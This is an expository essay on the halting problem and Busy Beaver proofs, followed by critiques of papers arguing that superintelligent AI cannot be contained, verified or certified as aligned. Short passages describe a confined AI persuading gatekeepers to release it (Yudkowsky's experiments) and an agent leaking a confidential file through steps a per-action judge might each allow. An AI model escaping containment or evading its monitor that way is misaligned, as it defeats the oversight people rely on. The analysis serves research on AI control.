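Another decider works backwards from the moment of halting, so it can prove that a machine never halts without anyone understanding what the machine does. One five-state machine behaves so irregularly over its first 10,000 steps that its run looks hopeless to analyse. It can halt only by reading a 0 in state C, so the decider works out which steps could have come just before that, and reaches a contradiction within three steps. The machine therefore cannot halt after more than three steps, and since it has already run for 10,000, it never halts.

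The final proof relied mostly on a more general idea. Blanchard and colleagues look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but none in which the machine halts, and in which every step from a member leads to another member. A machine with such a set can never halt. For the drifting machine, the set could be all configurations with state A and a tape of zeros. The set may include many configurations that the machine never visits, so a rough description of the machine's behaviour can be enough.

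The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. Most were on a list of 43 unsolved cases that Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published in 2003. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no step-by-step simulation could have reached it. The proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

An anonymous contributor, mxdys, completed the whole proof in Coq in 2024. It covers the list of machines as well as the deciders, so readers don't have to trust that nobody missed a case. This is a higher standard than Brady used for four states. He examined the last difficult machines by reading long printouts of their runs, and reported that he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The Coq proof confirmed his answer. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the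 five-state proof into Lean. The Lean version was completed on 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

### The six-state machines that remain

The same method leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to examine. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 1,303 were still unsolved on 30 October 2026. If machines that behave equivalently are counted as one, the total was 608, down from 1,064 at the end of July. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September 2026 describes the growing use of AI systems as a large factor in that month's rise in solved machines.

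Some of the remaining machines are hard to analyse because they encode difficult arithmetic problems. Antihydra, for example, starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 or an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, like heads and tails in coin flips, the odd ones should never get that far ahead. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. This is strong evidence that Antihydra runs forever, but not a proof, because the sequence isn't random. They warn that bad models of this kind have given a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt.

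Machines that do halt can also be hard to analyse. The longest known halting run of a six-state machine comes from one that mxdys found in June 2025. It lasts about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10 to the power 10. That is a tower of tens whose height is another tower of tens, whose height is a tower of about eight tens. No computer could ever carry out that run, so even the claim that a machine eventually halts can need a clever proof.

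No one has shown that any of these machines is beyond what ZF can settle. ZF can settle every machine with up to five states and, if it is consistent, cannot settle every machine with 215. Aaronson had earlier conjectured that the failure begins by 20 states. After the new six-state record, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to lower this to 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why, he answered, "Truthfully I have no idea." A long halting run shows that small machines can behave in complicated ways, but it is weak evidence about what ZF can prove, because whenever a machine halts, ZF can prove that it does.

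### Chaitin's bound

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin expressed such limits in terms of information by comparing the length of a program with the length of the axioms, both in bits.

Let F be a sound formal system, and let k be the length of a program that lists all of F's theorems. Suppose F settles whether each program of at most n bits halts, where the programs take no input. We can then write a program B that does the following:

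1. List F's theorems until they have settled the question for every program of at most n bits.
2. Run each of those that halt until it stops, and then stop.

B always halts, and its run contains a complete run of every halting program of at most n bits. The text of B consists of the k-bit program that lists theorems, the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some fixed instructions of length c. If this total is no more than n, then B is one of the programs that it runs. It would have to complete a full run of itself as one part of that same run, which is impossible. So F cannot settle every program of at most n bits once

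n ≥ k + c + log₂ n.

For example, suppose k + c is 10,000 bits. Writing the number 10,014 takes 14 bits, so B would be 10,014 bits long. F therefore leaves open at least one program of at most 10,014 bits.

Chaitin's best-known theorem uses the same trick. Almost all long texts are patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the text can print it. But F cannot prove, for any particular text, that the shortest program printing it is much longer than k bits. If it could, a short program could search F's proofs for one of this kind and print the text it was about, so the statement F proved would be false.

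The bound applies to settling *all* programs up to a certain size, and many enormous programs are easy to settle. For example, a million lines of code without loops or jumps will halt. The number k does not measure how strong the axioms are, because adding a million bits of true but useless axioms raises k without settling anything new. For ZF, the explicit machines are more informative than the general formula, because they show that a table of about 4,200 bits is enough to specify a machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle.

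### One program and all programs

For every formal system, the incompleteness theorems give a program whose behaviour the system cannot prove, but the program depends on the system. ZF cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, but the proof takes only a few lines if we add the axiom "ZF is consistent". The new system has its own program whose behaviour it cannot prove. Adding another axiom can settle that case, but the resulting system will again have such a program.

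For any program that runs forever, some sound system proves that it does, because we can add that claim to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. This doesn't help someone who doesn't already know that the claim is true. Choosing the right axioms for every program would require a method for deciding which programs run forever, and no program can do that.

It also means that proving that ZF cannot settle whether a particular program halts would show that the program never halts. If someone proved that ZF can neither prove nor refute that the Goldbach program halts, we would know that it never halts, because ZF could prove it if it did, and Goldbach's conjecture would therefore be true. Such a proof would have to use something stronger than ZF. As a reader called Fergus points out in the comments on Aaronson's post, showing that there is any statement ZF cannot prove shows that ZF is consistent, since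 an inconsistent system proves everything.

So when someone cannot predict a given program, they cannot learn from the theorems whether to keep trying. The program might be like Skelet #17, which needed a long proof, or like the 215-state machine, which needs a new axiom. Among the six-state machines that people had to examine, all but about 4 in 100 million have been solved, but this is weak evidence about useful software because most small machines do nothing interesting.

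## Arguments that the behaviour of advanced AI cannot be predicted

The halting theorem leaves open whether anyone can predict a particular program. Several authors nonetheless argue that a sufficiently advanced AI system must be unpredictable, or that nobody could ever prove it safe. Alfonseca and colleagues, whose argument drew a lot of press attention, conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans.

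### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine requires two functions:

- Harm(R, D) outputs "true" if running R on D will harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm outputs "true", and allows it otherwise.

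Checking whether a run is harmful must not itself harm anyone, so they infer that Harm has to simulate the run in isolation. Simulation isn't always necessary, since we could predict from its rules alone what the machine that drifts right forever will do, but their proof doesn't depend on this inference.

The proof that no program can compute Harm uses the same construction as the file manager example. A program called HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I, and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms humans and then stops. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I, so a program that computed Harm for every R and D would solve the halting problem. This gives Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

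HaltHarm isn't superintelligent, so to extend the theorem to machines that are, the paper assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run on, and that R's language contains the operation HarmHumans(). From this the paper derives Corollary 3, that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem.

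### From every program to one machine

Theorem 1 is correct, but it is about all programs. People who want to contain a particular machine only need Harm to give the correct answer for that machine's program, R.

The assumption about simulation is meant to close this gap, and it does for some machines. If R carries out whatever program it finds in D, including any commands to harm people, then predicting what R will do for every D is as hard as predicting what every program will do.

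But a machine that can simulate any program doesn't have to carry out that program's actions in the outside world. Consider a program that reads the text of any other program, runs it in a simulator with no access to the outside world, and prints "done" if it halts. No general method can predict whether this program will print "done" for a given input, but it is easy to prove that it will never do anything else to the outside world. Similarly, a language can contain a harmful command that a given program in that language never uses. The corollary needs a stronger premise than the stated assumption, namely that whether R causes harm can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation.

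Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption with Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that although a person could in principle carry out any program by hand, we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to work on. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that such a system could still surpass humans at all the tasks they routinely face.

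This is less reassuring for systems that write and run their own software, as coding assistants do, because their designers haven't seen that software in advance. The designers can still set a time limit and keep the software away from anything valuable.

CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra gives some reason to doubt this, since nobody designed it to be difficult, although it may turn out to be predictable. CSER accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

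### Blocking whatever nobody can clear

This definition of control requires blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. Without the second requirement, a controller could spend an hour searching for a proof that a run is harmless, allow the run if it finds one, and block it otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound and describes the machine correctly, no harmful run gets through. The controller would block some harmless runs, so it wouldn't meet the definition, but most people would say the machine was contained.

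A controller that blocks everything would also be safe, but it would be useless. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point about sealing a superintelligence in a cage that no signal can leave, which would forgo its benefits. So it is reasonable to demand that a controller allow a good deal of useful work. The theorem shows only that no controller can allow all the harmless runs and block all the others, which leaves open whether useful runs with a proof of harmlessness are rare.

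The impossibility result also depends on a change in how the paper defines "containable". In their glossary, Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting "when there is a reason to predict" harm and otherwise lets it act. A program might well be able to check for such a reason, for example by looking for a forbidden command. In the formal argument, the condition is instead that the run really is harmful, and no program can always check that.

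They accept that approximate solutions are possible, but say we would then have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". These errors need not be dangerous, because a cautious controller errs only by blocking harmless runs. The controller also has to decide before the run begins, whereas a monitor can step in later.

### Would predictable systems be too limited?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that designers could use only programs they can analyse. They acknowledge that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets a requirement) has been successful, for example in train scheduling. But they say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation, and would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input.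 They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The choice of language doesn't support this conclusion. Programmers use Turing-complete languages for nearly everything, including very simple programs. No method can analyse every program in such a language, but programmers can choose to write programs they can analyse. CSER points out that researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

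Epidemics and poverty raise a different problem. Suppose a program reads health data, always stops within an hour, and recommends a vaccination policy. We may be unable to foresee whether the policy will harm people because we don't know enough about diseases and societies, not because of the halting theorem. The formal argument represents harm as a single operation, HarmHumans(), and so leaves out the hard question of which ordinary-looking outputs cause harm.

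Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the Busy Beaver problem. Because tiny machines are already hard to analyse, they find it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine with a huge number of states would be harder. But a machine's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Antihydra is hard to analyse with only six states, while even very long programs are easy to analyse if they have no loops.

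Their closing discussion is more cautious than their title. They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that we are confident for practical purposes that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that we could justify the same confidence in a superintelligence, especially because machine learning makes assumptions about a system's behaviour harder to make. But they concede that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

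### Traits that depend on how a program works

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. This is too broad, because the number of states a machine has is such a property, and a program can easily count them.

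Fox (2024) bases an objection on this point in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He calls any set of Turing machines a *trait*. A trait is *semantic* if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to syntactic traits, which can depend on a machine's speed or on the steps it takes while running.

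Fox thinks that intelligence is syntactic because speed matters. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each query, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, even if the replies were just as good. He makes a similar case about containment, which he defines as not leaking dangerous information. Two machines might compute the same function, but if only one of them writes a secret on its tape and erases it before giving a harmless answer, someone watching that tape could read the secret. Fox concludes that it remains open whether a program can decide which machines are contained, though he agrees that no program can if containment depends only on outputs.

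Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter, but his objection doesn't affect Theorem 1, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove directly from the halting problem. The same method works on Fox's examples. Given any program T and input w, we can build a machine that simulates T on w in a code that reveals no secrets, then writes a secret on its tape if T halts. This machine is contained if and only if T runs forever on w. So no program can decide containment for every machine, unless the definition forbids such simulations.

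Requiring speed doesn't make intelligence decidable either. Let G be a machine fast enough to count as intelligent, and let T be any machine and w any input to it. We can build a new machine that, on any input x, first runs T on w for as many steps as x has symbols. If T has halted by then, the new machine loops forever. Otherwise, it passes x to G. If T never halts on w, the new machine gives all of G's answers after a short delay. If T does halt, the new machine gives no answer to any input beyond a certain length. So if an intelligent machine must answer every input, and the short delay doesn't disqualify it, any algorithm that could decide whether a machine is intelligent would also solve the halting problem.

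Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him in three out of five attempts. These results are a good reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they aren't evidence about decidability, because a program could correctly classify every machine even if people kept letting the dangerous ones out.

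Fox's distinction is more useful as advice to designers, because a test that works for every program has to depend on how programs work as well as on what they do.

### Systems built to halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the limit on arbitrary programs and concludes that designers should build safety in from the start. It assumes that people have written a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An AI model is *aligned* if the judge accepts its output for every input.

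No verifier can correctly decide for every model whether it is aligned, by the usual diagonal argument. Melo and colleagues propose building models from a few components that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that provably preserve it, instead of testing arbitrary models. This yields infinitely many systems with the property. Their simplest example of such a property is halting. One layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such layers.

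If the inputs also have a fixed length, alignment becomes decidable, since a tester can run the network on every possible input and show each output to the judge. But with inputs of only 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ cases. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, in which the judge examines each output the network produces. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a dummy output that the judge accepts. This output checking makes the combined system aligned no matter what the network does, without anyone having to predict the network's output.

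Halting matters because the filter needs an output to examine. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers solve this by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps. But if they put the model inside a larger loop, as they do when they build an agent, the whole system may again run forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the entire system, or a built-in mechanism that forces it into a final state it cannot leave. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists can examine each one carefully.

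They go too far when they write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n and reports whether T has stopped within n steps. It halts for every n, but no general method can tell whether such a program will ever report that T has stopped. To make such properties decidable, we also need to limit the size of the inputs, so that only finitely many cases remain.

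Even then, a system can halt promptly after doing something terrible. Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and that the main practical difficulty with the filter is writing the judge. Judging an agent is harder still, because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. For example, a judge that sees one action at a time might allow an agent to copy a confidential file into an empty shared folder, and later allow it to make the folder public. The guarantees that Melo and colleagues derive for components are also modest, such as halting or keeping a number between 0 and 1. It is unclear which components or ways of combining them would preserve anything like human values.

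### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

While Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether people can predict an AI system, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, ask what an AI system can predict about programs. They revised the paper for the conference FORC 2026 under the title *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The revised definitions are:

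- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The main theorem is that no system can have all three properties. One task in the proof is deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input.

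In the simplest version, the AI system A always stops and makes no random choices. They describe a "Gödel program" that works as follows:

1. Run A on the Gödel program's own text.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so the output is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this output, so the program stops and is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to output "don't know". But anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved.

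In this version, nobody needs to trust A, because the program takes no input and we can run it and watch it stop. The full version removes this shortcut and covers systems that make random choices or sometimes fail to stop. Its Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a *trace*, which is a step-by-step record of A running on P. The Gödel program checks whether the trace is valid and ends with A classifying P as well-behaved. If the trace passes both checks, the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of P's output. Otherwise, it stops.

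Suppose A is accurate. Then the Gödel program runs only programs that always stop, so it always stops too. Now suppose there were a valid trace in which A classifies the Gödel program as well-behaved. Given its own text and this trace, the Gödel program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A can never give the right answer about the Gödel program. In this case, no finite number of runs can confirm that the program stops on every input, but a person who trusts A can still prove it.

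Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. The result also applies to some finite problems. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within a trillion steps, halts at once if A outputs "no", and otherwise loops forever. A quick "no" would make the program halt in time, and a "yes" would make it loop forever, so A would be wrong either way. An accurate A must therefore run for nearly a trillion steps or output "don't know", while someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt in time.

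They also consider systems that may make mistakes but are *calibrated*. By their definition, if A outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "does not halt". They construct a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to test whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If it does, the program loops forever, and if it doesn't, the program stops. So if A outputs "halts" 80% of the time, the program halts at most 1% of the time, and if A does so 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time. At exactly 50%, the program usually keeps sampling forever. A can therefore be calibrated only if it never outputs "halts" for this program, in which case the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

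Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a calibrated A always abstains on this program, but they show only that it never outputs "halts". It could wrongly output "does not halt" a tenth of the time and stay within the permitted margin. A bigger limitation is that their definition of calibration applies to each program separately. Ordinarily, we call weather forecasters calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A system could be calibrated in this ordinary sense across many programs and still be badly wrong about the one designed to contradict it.

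### Where the human's advantage comes from

A person who solves the Gödel program assumes, without proof, that A is accurate. Giving A the same assumption would not help, because if A used it to conclude that the program is well-behaved, and gave that answer, the answer would be false and A would no longer be accurate. This resembles Gödel's second theorem, which says that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that retraining A to solve its Gödel program doesn't help for long, because the new system has a Gödel program of its own.

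So the human can assume that A is accurate, which A cannot do, but this doesn't require a greater ability to reason. The Gödel program contradicts only A, so a different AI system, no more capable than A, could make the same assumption and solve the problem immediately. We could also write a program that asks a particular mathematician whether it is well-behaved and then does the opposite. A could then know the answer, but the mathematician could not announce it without being wrong.

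A could even match the human by outputting "If I am accurate, this program is well-behaved", which is true and is all that the human has proved. The theorem excludes this output only because A must answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

It is also odd to let an unproved assumption count towards a provably correct solution. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true and some people assume it without proof. By the same standard, they could "prove" that the Goldbach program runs forever, and an accurate system that answered "don't know" would fall short of human-level reasoning.

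The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a stronger conclusion from Gödel's theorem. They argued that humans can see the truth of statements that a machine cannot prove, and so have mathematical insight that no machine can match. Critics reply that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this dispute by limiting their claim to systems that are accurate and that people trust.

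Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed that nobody can verify the safety of a general AI system, especially one that rewrites its own code. He rejects the idea that Melo and colleagues can escape undecidability by building finite systems that always halt.

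His argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects and relations between them. Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement describing a complete run that ends in a halt. If the machine halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the statement is true. If it never halts, the statement is false in every finite structure. A program that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm every true claim that a machine never halts, which would solve the halting problem, as in the proof of Gödel's first theorem.

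Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can in principle verify a single finite system, but that no method can establish safety across all possible finite hardware. This is correct, but Melo and colleagues don't need a guarantee for computers of every size, because someone who builds a system with a fixed amount of memory only needs a guarantee for that amount. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself could move to a new configuration, so the guarantee has to cover later configurations too. But if the system cannot exceed some maximum amount of memory, it still has only finitely many configurations.

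Gumbau Mezquita then studies self-modification, represented by a fixed rule that turns any program into a modified version of itself. The rule preserves safety for a given program if the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe. He shows that, under certain conditions, preserving safety is a non-trivial behavioural property. By Rice's theorem, no method can then decide for every program whether the rule preserves safety.

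From this he infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which by his definition is no longer a general AI. The main conclusion about self-modification depends on this step, which he calls immediate. The step is invalid because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program.

To illustrate the problem, let "safe" mean "halts on every input", a property that Gumbau Mezquita also uses as an example. Suppose that each new version of a program first runs the old version on the input 0. If the old version outputs 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise, it outputs the old version's answer to the actual input, plus 1. This rule meets all the conditions of his theorem. In particular, it turns a safe program that always outputs 0 into one that never halts.

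Suppose the first version of a program always outputs 1, the second always outputs 2, and so on. The system's behaviour never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that every version will halt on every input.

The example also contradicts his more modest claim that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. Here we know the current version will halt on 0, so we can run it on that input and see whether the answer is 0. Useful self-modifying systems may be much harder to analyse, but how much harder depends on which modifications their designers allow.

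Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one general AI supervise another would not solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor has to verify everything the other system could ever do. A supervisor that only checks each answer before anyone relies on it has a much smaller task.

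## Programs that always stop, and what it costs to predict them

Turing's theorem is about machines with an endless tape. Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so the halting problem is decidable for it, but this helps very little because the obvious way to decide it takes far too long.

### Finite memory

A computer with n bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has at most 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose it runs a program without receiving input along the way. Like the machine limited to 500 cells of tape, it must halt or repeat a state, in this case within 2ⁿ steps. We can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

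An ordinary laptop has more than 100 billion bits of memory, but even 300 bits, which is less than 38 bytes, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds to run through them, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The main obstacle to establishing what a finite computer will do is time. About twice the computer's memory is enough, because we can run two copies of the program side by side, with one taking two steps for each step of the other. If the program repeats itself, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one, and the two are then in the same state. Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are finite, but wrongly say that we would need a much bigger computer to establish what a given computer will do, then an even bigger one for that computer, and so on.

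We can often read a program instead of running it for a long time. A program that counts from 0 to 2³⁰⁰ and then stops needs slightly more than 300 bits of memory. No computer could finish running it, but we can see from the code that it halts.

### A limit on the number of steps

Halting also becomes decidable when we set a time limit. To find out whether a program P accepts an input within t steps, we can run it for t steps. This doesn't settle whether another method could always get the answer much sooner.

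The diagonal argument rules this out. Suppose that a program B answers this question correctly for every program and, once t is large enough, never takes more than t/2 steps. We write a program D whose input is the text of a program P and a number t:

1. Run B on the question "Does P accept the input (P, t) within t steps?"
2. If B outputs "yes", reject.
3. If B outputs "no", accept.

Now we run D on its own text and a large t. B takes at most t/2 steps and the rest of D's work takes far fewer, so D finishes within t steps. If B outputs "yes", D rejects, and if B outputs "no", D accepts. B is wrong either way, so no such B exists. The same argument works with 0.99t in place of t/2.

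A slower B can be correct because, by the time it outputs "no", the deadline has passed or is so close that D accepts too late to make that answer wrong.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, a result called the *time hierarchy theorem*. For example, some problems with an input of length n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². Panigrahy and Sharan's program that predicts its own next trillion steps relies on the same idea.

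The number of steps needed is enormous compared with the length of the question. Writing the number one trillion takes 13 digits, and each further digit multiplies the number of steps by ten. No method can therefore answer all such questions in *polynomial time*, meaning within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. This is a theorem that doesn't depend on any unproved assumptions.

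The proof doesn't work for programs with limited memory, because D needs enough memory to run B. Deciding whether a program with n bits of memory halts is *PSPACE-complete*, which means a polynomial-time method for it would lead to one for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Almost no computer scientists expect such a method to exist, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

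### Computational irreducibility

The time hierarchy theorem concerns methods that work for all programs. Stephen Wolfram made a bolder claim about individual systems in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He argued that what he calls *computationally irreducible* processes are common in nature and among simple programs. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than running it takes.

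Some long computations are reducible. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion performs about a trillion additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer at once: 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together at each step. In Rule 110, a cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. The next value is 0 if these three cells are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the pattern becomes 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001 over the next five steps.

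Rule 90 looks just as simple but has a shortcut. In this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. The same pattern holds for any number of steps that is a power of two, so we can predict a million steps with a handful of such jumps.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting a cell after t steps is *P-complete*. If a computer with a huge number of processors could make the prediction in far fewer than t rounds, every problem with a polynomial-time solution would allow a similar speed-up. Most researchers think that some of these problems don't allow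 one, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, P-completeness does not rule out smaller speed-ups, such as a method that is a thousand times faster than running the rule.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a definition closer to Wolfram's idea. Roughly, a sequence is irreducible if every program that computes its nth value must first produce something close to all the earlier values, from which each of them could be recovered with little extra work. The sums from 1 to n are not irreducible, because the formula gives the nth sum without computing the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can compute the nth value of an irreducible sequence much faster than by going through the steps.

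Proving that a particular system is irreducible is much harder. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in the central column of another automaton, Rule 30, takes a number of steps at least proportional to n. His broader claim that most complex-looking systems are irreducible is a conjecture, and our failure to find shortcuts is only weak evidence for it.

### Proving something about every input to a neural network

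A single pass through a neural network always ends and usually takes little compute, so the hard part is predicting the outputs for all possible inputs. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

In 2017, Guy Katz and four co-authors proved that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any input in a given region makes a given network's outputs break a given linear condition. We can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a polynomial-time method for finding a counterexample, or showing that none exists, would give us a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

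A small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose Ada and Ben may come to a party, and the host sets four rules. Let a be 1 if Ada comes and 0 if she doesn't, and define b in the same way for Ben. We give the network one unit for each rule:

| Rule | Unit |
|---|---|
| At least one of them comes | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| They don't both come | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
| If Ada comes, Ben comes | ReLU(a − b) |
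| If Ben comes, Ada comes | ReLU(b − a) |

Each unit outputs 1 if its rule is broken and 0 otherwise, so the four outputs add up to 0 only if the guests obey every rule. But the network also accepts values between 0 and 1, and if a and b are both ½, the sum is 0 even though each guest must either attend or not. We therefore add a − ReLU(2a − 1) to the network's output. This equals a when a is at most ½ and 1 − a when it is larger, so it is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. We do the same for b.

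The final output is now 0 if and only if a and b describe a guest list that obeys all the rules. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that no such list exists. The proof is easy here because the rules contradict each other. Without the last rule, Ben could come alone, and the output for a = 0 and b = 1 would be 0.

A verification tool has no information about the guests the network represents, but it can split the range of each input at ½. If a and b are both at most ½, the unit for the first rule outputs 1 − a − b. Adding the other two terms, a and b, gives 1, and the other units can only increase the total. Similar calculations for the other three quarters show that the output is never below 1, so four short calculations cover infinitely many inputs.

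With 100 guests, however, splitting every range in two gives about 10³⁰ pieces. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems that use the same kind of encoding, with 2 to 100 yes-or-no variables. Four of the competing tools each solved all 100 problems within a total time limit of less than three hours. The tools can often rule out a huge number of pieces at once, so they don't have to examine every piece. But because the problem is NP-complete, we know of no method that solves it quickly for every network.

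### Language models that write intermediate steps

A language model computes each *token*, a word or piece of a word, with one pass through a network. It then adds the token to the text and runs again. If it can write any number of tokens and read all of them back, the text can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the model writes the symbol the head leaves behind, the direction of the move and the new state. To find the symbol now under the head, it looks up what it wrote the last time the head was over that cell.

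Several theorems make this precise for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Jorge Pérez and his co-authors assumed the network could store numbers with unlimited precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed that precision that grows slowly with the length of the text is enough, and that the network needs only about as many intermediate tokens as the Turing machine takes steps. These results show that suitable networks exist, but not that training produces them.

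A real model has a fixed *context window* (the amount of text it can process at once) and stores numbers with limited precision, so it is a finite machine and questions about its behaviour are decidable. When output length is limited, as it usually is, the simplest way to predict the answer to a single prompt is to run the model.

Running a model on every possible prompt is infeasible. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of just eight tokens. Faster methods may exist for particular models, but no known method is fast for every model, because proving that a property holds for all inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for a single pass through a ReLU network.

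### Can anyone certify that a system is aligned?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every aligned system.
- *Tractability*: it runs in polynomial time.

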